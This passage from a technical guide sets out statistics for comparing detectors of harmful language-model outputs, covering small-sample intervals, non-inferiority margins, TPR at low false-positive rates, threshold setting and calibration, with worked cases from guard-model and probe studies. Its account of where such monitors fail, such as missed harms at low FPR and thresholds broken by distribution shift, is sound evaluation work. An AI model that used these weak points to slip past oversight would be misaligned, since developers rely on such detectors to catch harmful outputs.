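The same problems affect simpler measures. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against the usual error bars in small tests of language models. These error bars extend 1.96 standard errors either side of an average. They are justified by the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed.

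One study simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, using 100 different true accuracies and 200 datasets for each. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time. On a real test of 20 questions about using software tools, some of the usual intervals extended above 100% and others had zero width.

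For a proportion, they recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the test. They use a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), and the interval is its middle 95%. If a detector flags all 20 harmful outputs in a test set, the usual interval for its TPR runs from 100% to 100%, Wilson's from 84% to 100%, and the Bayesian one from 84% to 99.9%.

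The simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because they draw the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that it uses as its prior. This makes its average coverage correct by construction. Bowyer and colleagues also tested cases where the prior was wrong, such as models that nearly always do well. The Bayesian method's coverage was generally no worse than the usual method's, and often better. This result is weaker than the main one but still supports their advice.

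They agree with the objection that the usual method works when its assumptions hold, but point out that it is hard to know in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are about as easy to use and do no worse in large samples. They also address the objection that Bayesian methods take more computation, saying the extra is negligible compared with the computation needed to run the language models.

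Anglin (2026) reached similar conclusions about text classifiers in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. The simulations used 10 to 250 texts and true performance values between 0.5 and 0.95. The usual interval and the basic bootstrap were the least accurate, and Wilson's interval was among the better ones. With 30 harmful outputs and a TPR of 88%, the usual interval runs from 76% to nearly 100%, and Wilson's runs from 72% to 96%.

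Bowyer and colleagues would replace the bootstrap, but Anglin shows how to repair it. Before resampling, the researcher adds one or two invented outputs to each cell of the two-by-two table that counts outputs as flagged or unflagged and harmful or benign. The resamples can then include a miss even if the detector caught every harmful output, so its interval no longer has zero width. The method also works for F1, which has no Wilson interval because it is not a simple proportion.

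Neither paper tests intervals for AUROC. For TPR, their sample sizes count only harmful outputs, so a test set with 2,000 benign outputs and 20 harmful ones is a sample of 20. A Bayesian interval is harder to construct for AUROC than for TPR. The Bayesian bootstrap, which gives the outputs random weights instead of drawing them at random, still fails when the detector separates the harmful and benign outputs perfectly, because the AUROC is 1 whatever the weights. The researcher has to make an assumption about harmful outputs outside the test set, for example by choosing a distribution for the scores. With only 20 harmful outputs, there is little data to check that assumption.

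## Does a non-significant difference mean the simple detector is as good?

A non-significant difference does not show that the simple detector is as good as the complex one. A p-value above 0.05 can mean that the two perform about equally well, or that the test set was too small to reveal a difference. A developer who prefers the simple detector because it is cheaper may mistake this result for evidence that the two are equally good. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* notes that researchers still routinely report non-significant results as "no difference", despite long-standing warnings.

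Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, criticize large projects that repeated earlier studies and counted two non-significant results as a successful replication. Researchers can almost always get two such results by using small enough samples. Similarly, a developer can make a simple detector look as good as a complex one by testing both on very few outputs.

A non-significant difference can be consistent with a large gap between the detectors, as the confidence interval for the paired difference shows. Suppose two detectors tested on the same 20 harmful and 200 benign outputs have identical measured AUROCs near 0.90, each with a standard error of 0.047 from the formula in the previous section. If the correlation between the two estimates is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is also about 0.047. The p-value is 1, but the 95% interval for the difference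 runs from −0.09 to 0.09, so the simple detector could be much worse or much better.

### Overlapping intervals

Some researchers instead compare the two detectors' separate intervals and treat any overlap as a tie. This ignores the correlation between the two AUROCs. In this example, the paired test is significant once the gap reaches 0.09, but the separate 95% intervals overlap until it reaches 0.18. If two 95% intervals do not overlap, however, p is below 0.05, as *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, points out.

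Narrower intervals do not solve the problem. In simulations with two separate samples, *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that checking 84% intervals for overlap came closest to a test with a 5% error rate. With paired detectors, the right confidence level depends on the correlation. If the standard errors are equal, that level is about 67% for a correlation of 0.5 and 46% for 0.8. A researcher who knows the correlation can calculate the interval for the difference, so there is no reason to check for overlap.

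### How many outputs are enough?

The power of a test is the probability that it finds a true difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and it will do so 80% of the time if the true difference is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or about 2.8 standard errors in total.

With a standard error of 0.047, a two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.13, such as between AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.77. If the true difference is 0.03, the power is only about 10%, so about nine in ten such comparisons would find no significant difference even though one detector is better.

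Detecting a difference of 0.03 with 80% power requires a standard error of 0.03/2.8, or 0.0107, about 4.4 times smaller than the current one. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the test set has to be about 19 times as large, with about 380 harmful and 3,800 benign outputs. A balanced set of about 440 of each would be equally precise, with 60 more harmful outputs but 3,360 fewer benign ones.

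The correlation matters almost as much as the difference. If it is 0.8 instead of 0.5, about 150 harmful and 1,500 benign outputs are enough. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, give figures for balanced test sets, using the correlation between the scores themselves. These are the numbers needed in each class for 80% power when the scores are continuous:

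| AUROCs | Score correlation 0.5 | Score correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.82 | 2,092 | 909 |
| 0.80 and 0.84 | 517 | 225 |

For scores with only a few levels, they give 3,018 instead of 2,092. But they used a different formula for each type of score, so part of the increase may come from the difference in formulas.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence

To show that a simple detector is good enough, a researcher has to reverse the null hypothesis. The researcher first fixes a non-inferiority margin, the largest acceptable loss of performance. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* then gives the null hypothesis that the new test is worse than the standard one by at least the margin. The researcher rejects it if the whole confidence interval for the difference in AUROC (simple minus complex) lies above the negative of the margin. A small test set now makes it harder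 to show that the simple detector is good enough, because a wide interval will usually extend below that limit.

Here are three invented results with a margin of 0.03:

| Result for the simple detector | Difference in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superior | 0.030 | 0.010 to 0.050 |
| Non-inferior | −0.005 | −0.025 to 0.015 |
| Inconclusive | −0.005 | −0.095 to 0.085 |

The last two results have the same measured difference, and neither is significant, but only the non-inferior one justifies replacing the complex detector. A simple detector can also be significantly worse and still non-inferior, for example with an interval from −0.020 to −0.002. It is worse, but by an amount the developer had already decided to accept.

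A researcher who tests for superiority only after establishing non-inferiority does not need to correct for running two tests. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports an analysis planned this way.

Equivalence is stricter than non-inferiority because the whole confidence interval for the difference must lie between minus the margin and plus the margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST). One test rules out a loss as large as the margin, and the other rules out a gain that large. If each test uses a 5% cut-off, this is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies within those limits. A developer choosing a cheaper detector normally needs only non-inferiority, since it doesn't matter if the simple detector is better.

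The whole interval must fall within the margin, not just the estimate. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a method for speeding up language models made them comply with more harmful requests, using a margin of 3 percentage points. On 889 requests, increases of 0.6 and 0.8 points on two models passed, but an increase of 2.6 points on a third failed because its interval extended past 3. *WitnessGym* (2026) applied the same rule to test whether LLM judges could tell artificially inserted software bugs from real ones. It counted a judge as equivalent to guessing if the interval lay between 0.45 and 0.55. One AUROC interval reached 0.5525, so the paper did not claim equivalence on that measure.

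In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) found that a transparent model was clearly non-inferior to all nine alternatives. The model predicts from survey answers whether a person has had a heart attack, by adding up a separate contribution from each answer and from some pairs of answers. The test set of 88,413 people, about 5,000 of whom had had a heart attack, was large enough for a margin of only 0.005. The transparent model's average AUROC was 0.8430, and the best alternative's was 0.8440. The transparent model beat one alternative by 0.0042 (90% interval 0.0031 to 0.0053). It scored the test set in 0.1 seconds, while the best alternative took 19 minutes. These results come from 37 survey answers per person, though, and a large language model may have more of an advantage on free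 text.

The sample size calculation for non-inferiority is similar to the one for a difference. If the two detectors are equally good, showing that the simple one is less than 0.03 worse takes the same 380 harmful and 3,800 benign outputs. Halving this margin quadruples both numbers. If the simple detector is actually 0.01 worse, the true difference is only 0.02 from the margin, and the researcher needs 2.25 times as many outputs.

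Few published claims of equivalence meet this standard. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed language model performs about as well as the original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance. The paper also compared two compression methods on 1,000 maths questions. The resulting models' accuracies differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but on 17.7% of the questions only one model was right. Similarly, two detectors with nearly equal AUROCs can miss different harmful outputs.

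Singh calculates that 2,730 questions would give 80% power to show equivalence within 2 points. That number is too low, because the formula gives each of the two one-sided tests 80% power separately. If the true difference is zero, the chance of passing both is only about 60%, and raising it to 80% would take about 3,780 questions.

### Choosing the margin

Published margins for AUROC vary by a factor of 20. Bin Tareaf and colleagues used 0.005, *Physicians’ Disease Severity Ratings are Non-Inferior to the Emergency Severity Index* used 0.01, and *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* used 0.05. *Noninferiority and Equivalence Evaluation of Clinical Performance*, which compares ways of displaying mammograms, tried 0.05 and 0.10. At 0.10, three of six pairs of devices had equivalent AUROCs, and two others would have needed margins of 0.118 and 0.133. At 0.05, few comparisons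 of AUROC, accuracy or TPR showed equivalence.

Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, plans a test closer to the choice between simple and complex detectors. It will check whether a classifier that reads a few structured fields can detect misaligned AI outputs as well as one that reads the whole conversation, using a margin of 0.05 and about 500 interactions in each of three professional domains. Tempest-Walters argues that easier auditing is worth a loss of that size, but also bases the margin on common practice in diagnostic studies and the cost of larger samples. The last two reasons do not show how much harm would go undetected because of the loss.

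A developer can work this out by converting the margin into missed outputs. Suppose the complex detector has an AUROC of 0.90, the developer accepts an FPR of 5%, and scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes. The complex detector then catches 567 of every 1,000 harmful outputs. A simple detector that is worse by exactly the margin would catch fewer:

| Loss of AUROC | Additional misses per 1,000 harmful outputs |
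|---|---|
| 0.005 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 31 |
| 0.03 | 87 |
| 0.05 | 138 |
| 0.10 | 242 |

Here, a margin of 0.05 means missing almost a quarter of the harmful outputs that the complex detector would have caught. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to missed outputs and on what the developer could do with the money saved. The conversion from margin to missed outputs depends on the shape of the ROC curves, so it is safer to set the margin directly on the TPR at the FPR the developer intends to use. *Evaluation of single-view contrast-enhanced mammography as novel reading strategy* similarly treated a loss of more than 10% in TPR as unacceptable.

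The researcher has to fix the equivalence margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could easily choose one that the detector passes. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues acknowledge that they set theirs after running the first two models, although they fixed the analysis of the 889 requests before generating the answers.

Another option is to report the narrowest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. With 20 harmful and 200 benign outputs and no measured difference, that margin is 0.09. This is useful, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that a margin taken from the data rules out only larger effects. It does not show equivalence, because nobody has argued that a loss of 0.09 would be harmless. The paper also warns that small effects can accumulate over repeated rounds. For example, a developer who replaces a detector three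 times, accepting a loss of up to 0.03 each time, could lose 0.09 in total without failing a test.

### A lexical baseline that looked as good

Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, compared four detectors of wrong answers. Wrong answers are not necessarily harmful, but the statistical problem is the same. Two language models with about 3 billion parameters, one Llama and one Qwen, each answered 200 questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The simplest detector, token margin, uses the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer. The other three use five more answers that the model generates to the same question. The lexical baseline measures how many words the answers share. Semantic entropy uses a second neural network to group the additional answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. SelfCheckGPT uses the same network to count how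 many of them contradict the original answer.

The AUROCs, with 95% bootstrap intervals, were:

| Detector | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Token margin | 0.718 (0.573 to 0.838) | 0.887 (0.815 to 0.946) |
| Lexical baseline | 0.836 (0.746 to 0.908) | 0.873 (0.767 to 0.965) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499 to 0.859) | 0.892 (0.798 to 0.964) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543 to 0.883) | 0.856 (0.720 to 0.960) |

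Before the experiment, Mittal and Mittal predicted that the lexical baseline would fall within the interval of semantic entropy or SelfCheckGPT on at least one of the two models. It fell within both intervals on both models, and they called it "statistically indistinguishable" from the more complex detectors. This was the wrong criterion because wider intervals make it easier to meet, although fixing it in advance stopped them from choosing a convenient one later.

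The intervals were wide because Llama gave only 12 correct answers and Qwen only 5. With 5 correct answers, each one determines a fifth of the AUROC. Mittal and Mittal acknowledge in their limitations that these small numbers directly caused the overlap.

They do not report intervals for the paired differences, but a reader can estimate them from the separate intervals by assuming a correlation. For the lexical baseline minus semantic entropy, the estimates are:

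| Assumed correlation | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 to 0.34 | −0.15 to 0.11 |
| 0.5 | −0.01 to 0.30 | −0.11 to 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 to 0.27 | −0.08 to 0.04 |

These figures are rough because the normal approximation is poor with so few correct answers. On Llama, the lexical baseline is probably not much worse than semantic entropy, and it would be significantly better if the correlation were 0.8. On Qwen, the result is inconclusive because the baseline could be 0.08 worse even with the highest correlation. The data therefore do not show that the detectors are equally good on either model.

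If the differences between detectors within each model are too uncertain to identify the best one, they also cannot establish the paper's main claim, that the ranking of the detectors "actively inverts" between the two models. The rank correlation is −0.80, but 4 of the 24 possible orderings of four detectors would give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, so a random order would produce an inversion this strong one time in six.

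The lexical baseline also needs more computation than it first appears to. The paper's list of contributions says that the baseline needs "no stochastic sampling", but the methods section says that it uses the five additional answers. It doesn't need the second neural network, but those answers still have to be generated. Token margin is the only one of the four that needs neither.

Mittal and Mittal released every answer's score, so other researchers could calculate the paired intervals properly. A firm conclusion would still need much more data. If the correlation is 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.03 between the lexical baseline and semantic entropy with 80% power would take about 3,800 questions for Qwen and 11,000 for Llama.

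## Which detector is better at a tolerable false alarm rate?

AUROC covers every FPR from 0 to 100%, but most developers can tolerate only a very low one. In the first section's example of live use, one output in 1,000 is harmful and detector A has a TPR of 80%. Lowering its FPR from 5%, while keeping the same TPR, would have this effect on 100,000 outputs:

| FPR | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
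|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 999 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 89% |

At prevalence π, the precision in the last column is π × TPR/(π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR). When harm is rare, precision depends far more on the FPR than on the TPR. At an FPR of 1%, catching all 100 harmful outputs instead of 80 would raise precision only from 7.4% to 9.1%. A team that can review 200 flags per 100,000 outputs needs an FPR of about 0.1%, so only the far left edge of the ROC curve is relevant to that team.

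### TPR at a fixed FPR

The most direct measure is the TPR at the highest FPR the developer would accept, often 1%. The researcher finds the threshold that 1% of benign outputs exceed, then calculates the share of harmful outputs above it. Like AUROC, this measure does not depend on prevalence. However, it depends heavily on the few benign outputs with the highest scores, which AUROC does not. In a test set with 750 benign outputs, the seven or eight highest scores among them determine the threshold.

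If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a TPR of 30% at an FPR of 1%. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to 50%, 0.98 to 72% and 0.99 to 83%. A gap of 0.01 in AUROC between two very good detectors can therefore mean one catches 11 more of every 100 harmful outputs.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* found gaps of this kind between two methods similar to the linear probe. Both score a prompt by how far its activations lie along one direction. The first uses the difference between the average activations of 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts as its direction. The second starts with that direction and adjusts it to maximize a smooth version of AUROC. The study tested both on 12 small language models, with 670 harmful and 750 benign prompts, and ran several existing detectors on the same prompts.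 The last column below, which is not from the paper, gives the TPR that each AUROC would imply if the scores were normally distributed as above.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR implied by AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (guard model) | 0.998 | 99.6% | 96% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guard model) | 0.994 | 93.2% | 89% |
| Adjusted direction (mean of 12) | 0.982 | 79.7% | 74% |
| Difference of averages (mean of 12) | 0.975 | 70.6% | 67% |
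| Latent Guard (another probe) | 0.959 | 57.6% | 55% |
| ShieldGemma (guard model) | 0.939 | 30.4% | 44% |

The two directions differ by 0.007 in AUROC and by 9 points in TPR. The paper concludes that AUROC alone is the wrong summary for such detectors. This is right about the size of the differences, which look trivial in AUROC. But both measures rank all six detectors in the same order, so a developer who picked the detector with the highest AUROC would also have got the highest TPR. Most of the TPRs are also close to what the AUROCs imply.

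ShieldGemma is the exception. Its TPR is well below the implied one because a third of the benign prompts came from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. When the benign prompts were all ordinary instructions, ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts at an FPR of 1%, depending on the harmful prompts' source. When they were all from XSTest, it caught 15% to 31%. A TPR at a fixed FPR therefore means little unless the researcher also describes the benign examples.

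The TPR can also fall sharply while the AUROC stays high. In the study, a direction fitted to the instruction-trained version of the language model Gemma 3 had an AUROC of 0.979 and a TPR of 75.1% on that version. A direction fitted to the version without instruction training had an AUROC of 0.922 and a TPR of 17.5% when applied to the instruction-trained version.

### Partial AUROC

Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR. Dividing it by that FPR gives the average TPR over the range. Detectors C and D from the discussion of AUROC both have a full AUROC of 0.75, but for FPRs up to 10%, C's average TPR is 52.5% and D's is 10%. Some software rescales the partial area so that a detector no better than chance gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. On that scale, C gets 0.75 and D gets 0.53, so readers need to know which version a paper uses.

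Partial AUROC averages the TPR over a range of FPRs, so one or two benign outputs affect it less than they affect the TPR at a single FPR. However, someone has to choose the range, and if the ROC curves cross inside it, a different upper limit may change which detector scores higher. The average also includes FPRs lower than the developer needs.

A two-way version also requires a minimum TPR and counts only the area above it. *DACTYL* (Thorat and Caines, 2025) uses this version to compare detectors of AI-written text because it gives lower scores than AUROC and shows larger differences between detectors. Those differences are useful only if the FPR and TPR limits match what a user of the detector would accept.

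### Precision-recall area

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (the TPR) as the threshold falls. A common way to calculate the area under it is to average the precision at each point where the threshold passes a harmful output. In the nine-output example, the simple detector ranks the outputs h1, b1, h2, h3, b2, b3, h4, b4, b5. The precision is 1/1 at h1, 2/3 at h2, 3/4 at h3 and 4/7 at h4, which average 0.75. The complex detector's average is 0.95.

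Unlike AUROC, this area depends on prevalence. If the test set contained ten copies of each benign output, the simple detector's area would fall to 0.38 and the complex one's to 0.82, while their AUROCs would stay at 0.75 and 0.95. A useless detector's area roughly equals the prevalence, so 0.38 is a poor result when half the outputs are harmful and a fairly good one when 1% are. Detectors can therefore be compared on this measure only at the same prevalence.

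Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on real outputs in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. Seven language models answered 1,000 test prompts, giving 6,998 usable prompt-response pairs, and an LLM judge labelled 3.56% of them harmful. The best detector was a version of Llama Guard 3 that they had fine-tuned on similar pairs, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.885 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.93). When they showed it only the prompt, the area fell to 0.052, barely above the 0.036 expected from random guessing.

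They also picked the threshold with the best F1 on validation data and applied it to the test set. Precision was 75% and recall was 88%, which implies about 73 false alarms among 6,749 benign responses, an FPR of 1.1%. If one response in 1,000 were harmful, the same TPR and FPR would give a precision of only 7.5%.

### Setting thresholds on separate data

A researcher can read the TPR at 1% FPR directly off the test set's ROC curve, as the study of harmful intent did, which makes the FPR 1% by construction. In deployment, a developer has to set the threshold before the new outputs arrive. A realistic test therefore sets the threshold on validation data, then measures both the TPR and the FPR on the test set.

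The threshold is itself an estimate. Suppose a developer takes the benign validation outputs and flags everything that scores at least as high as the top 1% of them. The true FPR on new outputs of the same kind averages about 1%, but it varies with the validation sample:

| Benign validation outputs | Threshold | Middle 95% of true FPRs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | highest score | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest score | 0.5% to 1.7% |
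| 10,000 | 100th highest score | 0.8% to 1.2% |

For a detector with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.90, the TPR is 22% at an FPR of 0.5% and 38% at an FPR of 1.7%. Even with 1,000 benign validation outputs, random error in setting the threshold can matter more than the difference between two detectors.

A cautious developer may want 95% confidence that the true FPR is below a limit α. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses a rule for this that makes no assumption about the distribution of scores. The strictest threshold available from the validation data is the highest benign score, with an alarm only for scores above it. This threshold fails to keep the FPR below α only if all n benign validation scores fall outside the top fraction α of the benign score distribution, which has a probability of (1 − α)ⁿ. For that probability to be 5% or less, n must be at least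 ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α). A limit of 10% requires 29 benign outputs, 5% requires 59, 1% requires 299 and 0.1% requires 2,995.

The same arithmetic applies to measuring an FPR on the test set. If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 benign outputs, the upper 95% bound on its FPR is about 1%. A test set with 200 benign outputs is therefore too small to confirm an FPR of 1%, even if the detector raises no false alarms on it.

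These numbers are minimums. With 299 benign outputs, the threshold has to be above all of their scores, which may make the detector miss most harmful outputs. With 1,000, the developer can set the threshold at the fifth-highest score and keep the same confidence, even though four benign validation outputs would then raise an alarm.

None of this helps if the new outputs differ from the validation data. In one of Gao's datasets, which contains actions by AI agents, a probe's threshold should have kept the FPR below 10%, but the probe flagged 14 of 75 benign test cases, or 18.7%. If the validation and test data had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

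Thorat and Caines report a more extreme failure. On their original test data, detectors trained in the usual way were slightly better at spotting AI-written student essays than detectors trained with an objective related to AUROC. On essays from other datasets, the lowest FPR was 91% among the usual detectors and 0.7% among the others, with similar TPRs of 86% and 84%. The usual detectors would be useless to a school with essays like these, because they would flag at least nine in ten human writers.

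### Testing the difference at the same FPR

Two detectors' TPRs can be compared meaningfully only at the same FPR. The detector with an AUROC of 0.90 has a TPR of 30% at an FPR of 1% and 40% at an FPR of 2%, so two identical copies of it would appear to differ by 10 points if the researcher allowed one twice as many false alarms. Detectors can easily end up with different FPRs when a researcher leaves them all at a default threshold of 0.5. The exception is a detector with both a higher TPR and a lower FPR than the other, which is better at those two thresholds without any adjustment.

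Once the thresholds are set, McNemar's test compares the two TPRs on the same harmful outputs, using only the outputs that one detector flags and the other misses. The coin-toss calculation in the first section, which gave p = 0.021 for a split of 9 to 1, was the exact form of this test. The more common form is an approximation. It divides the squared difference by the sum, (9 − 1)²/(9 + 1) = 6.4, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution, which gives p = 0.011. With only 10 disagreements, the exact form is safer. The same test on the benign outputs compares the FPRs.

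McNemar's test treats the thresholds as fixed, so it suits a developer choosing between two detectors whose thresholds are already set, provided their FPRs on the test set are close. It is unsuitable for claims about the detectors' TPRs at an FPR of exactly 1%, because it doesn't account for the uncertainty about which thresholds give that FPR.

The paired bootstrap can include this uncertainty if the program recalculates each detector's threshold from the benign outputs drawn in each round. If it kept the original thresholds, the interval would be too narrow. The same procedure works for partial AUROC and precision-recall area. As with AUROC, when several outputs share a prompt, as they do in the data of Mishra and colleagues, the program has to draw prompts with all their outputs. The bootstrap cannot make up for having too few benign outputs, though. With 100 benign outputs, the threshold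 for an FPR of 1% depends on the top few scores in every round.

### A high AUROC with too few detections

Gao tested whether probes with high AUROCs also work as alarms. Two of the datasets had enough data for a clear answer. One asks whether a user's message involves high stakes, and the other whether a language model will refuse a request, so neither has labels for harmful outputs. The detector with the highest AUROC on both combined a probe with a detector that reads the text. Before analysing the results, Gao required a TPR of at least 80% at two FPR limits, 5% and 10%, with thresholds from separate data:

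| Dataset | AUROC | 5% limit: TPR (actual FPR) | 10% limit: TPR (actual FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |

All four TPRs fall short of the 80% requirement, though that was Gao's own choice and another user might accept less. The cautious thresholds kept most of the actual FPRs well below the limits, especially on the high-stakes data, which had only 69 negative examples for setting the thresholds. Part of the shortfall on that data is therefore due to a lack of examples, and the combined detector might do better with a more precise threshold. Caution explains less of the shortfall on the refusals, which had 372 negative examples. With an ordinary threshold for the 5% limit, the probe alone still reached a TPR of only 75% on them.

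A simple detector also beat a more complex one on the refusal data. The text-based detector, which included forecasts from a language model with 14 billion parameters, had a TPR of 61% and an actual FPR of 4.7% at the 5% limit. The probe alone had a TPR of 72% and an FPR of 1.8%. The paired bootstrap interval for the difference in TPR was 7.5 to 13.9 points. Some test requests had also appeared in the training data, but the probe still had the higher TPR on the 762 that had not, at 71% against 62%.

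On the data about AI agents, one version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% FPR limit. The AUROC measures how well the probe ranks single runs, but each case contains up to ten runs, and the probe flags the case if any of them scores above the threshold. If a harmless run has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent harmless runs have a 40% chance of at least one. Keeping the false alarm rate at 5% for whole cases therefore requires a much higher threshold than for single runs. The same applies to any detector that checks a conversation repeatedly, so a developer has to decide whether the FPR limit is for each check, each answer or each conversation.

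Gao also trained a detector to maximize partial AUROC for FPRs up to 10%. On the refusal data, its full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its TPR rose from 78% to 81% and its actual FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Choosing by full AUROC would therefore have picked the detector that did worse at this limit. This is weak evidence for the training method because Gao had already seen the test results. A similar attempt for the 5% limit also lowered the TPR from 72% to 57%.

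### A guard with almost no thresholds to choose from

Some detectors cannot reach a low FPR because too many of their scores are tied at the top. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared two guard models that read a request, the answer and sometimes an image. The reasoning guard has 3 billion parameters and writes about 238 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, while ResponseGuard has 2 billion parameters and returns only a probability of harm. On harmful answers, their average F1 scores were nearly equal, at 76.6% for the reasoning guard and 77.3% for ResponseGuard. The reasoning guard took about 10 seconds per verdict and ResponseGuard took 0.07 seconds.

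Their scores looked very different. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of the probabilities were at 0 or 1, probably because the verdict is almost certain once the model has written out its reasons. At an FPR of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. For example, if a guard gives a score of 1 to 80% of harmful answers and 10% of benign ones, no threshold can separate those answers. The only way to reach an FPR of 1% is to flag a random tenth of them, which lowers recall from 80% to 8%.

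Averaging the guard's verdicts over several rounds of reasoning would produce few scores between 0 and 1, because when Na had the guard reason again about the same input, the verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. Each additional round would also take another 10 seconds.

ResponseGuard's scores were spread over the whole range, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points, so a developer can adjust its threshold. However, Na doesn't report its TPR at an FPR of 1%, so it is unclear how many harmful answers it would catch at that rate. In the one test that resembled live use, ResponseGuard checked each answer after every sentence. It stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of benign ones. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful, only about one interruption in 300 would be correct. Na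 chose that threshold to stop harmful answers early and recommends a stricter one where false alarms are a serious problem.

### Why AUROC is still worth reporting

AUROC is more stable in small samples because it uses every output, while the TPR at a low FPR depends on a handful of benign ones. The confidence intervals in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* show how much this matters. These are the results for a version of the language model Qwen 2.5 without its refusal behaviour:

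| Method | AUROC (95% interval) | TPR at 1% FPR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted direction | 0.981 (0.975 to 0.986) | 72% (46% to 84%) |
| Difference of averages | 0.961 (0.952 to 0.969) | 53% (33% to 62%) |

With 750 benign prompts, the AUROC intervals do not overlap, so the adjusted direction is significantly better by that measure. The measured TPR gap is 19 points, but the TPR intervals overlap widely, so it is unclear how much better the adjusted direction is at a tolerable false alarm rate. A paired interval for the difference might resolve this, but the paper does not give one.

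AUROC also needs no chosen threshold, which helps when readers of a published comparison have different limits on false alarms, as a hospital and a games company would. A researcher who reports results at only one FPR may have picked it because their preferred detector does better there. Fixing the FPR before the test removes that suspicion, but the result is still useful only to readers with a similar limit.

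A developer who knows the highest tolerable FPR should choose the detector with the higher TPR at that FPR, if there are enough benign outputs to measure that FPR. Benign outputs are usually easy to collect, and several thousand would make an FPR of 1% measurable, though the precision of the TPR still depends on the number of harmful outputs. With only 200 benign outputs, the developer can still use AUROC to rule out a poor detector, but can't tell how a good one performs at an FPR of 1%.

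## How is a detector's calibration checked?

A detector is calibrated if P(harmful | score = p) = p for every p, meaning that a fraction p of the outputs with score p are harmful. A developer who only needs a threshold with a tolerable false positive rate can ignore calibration, because that threshold depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration matters when the developer uses the scores as probabilities, for example to estimate how many harmful outputs a day's traffic contains, or to flag outputs whose probability of harm exceeds a limit based on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed harmful output.

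As the first section showed, a detector can rank outputs well and be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Even an AUROC of 1 does not guarantee good calibration, because a detector could reach it by giving every harmful output a score of 0.03 and every benign one 0.02.

Calibration is a property of groups of outputs, so a calibrated detector can still be wrong about single outputs. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) describes a guard model that gave the harmless refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 98% probability of being safe, but gave another harmless refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", only 41%.

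### Probability of harm or confidence in the label

Machine learning papers often check a different property, which is whether a detector's confidence matches the share of its labels that are correct. Confidence here is the probability of whichever label the detector chose, so a harm probability of 0.1 becomes a confidence of 0.9 in the label "benign". Liu and colleagues measure calibration this way, as do Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) in *Safety Reconstructed*.

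The two versions can disagree. Here is an invented detector with a threshold of 0.5:

| Probability of harm | Outputs | Harmful | Confidence in the label | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 10 | 0.7 | 90 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 50 | 0.7 | 50 |

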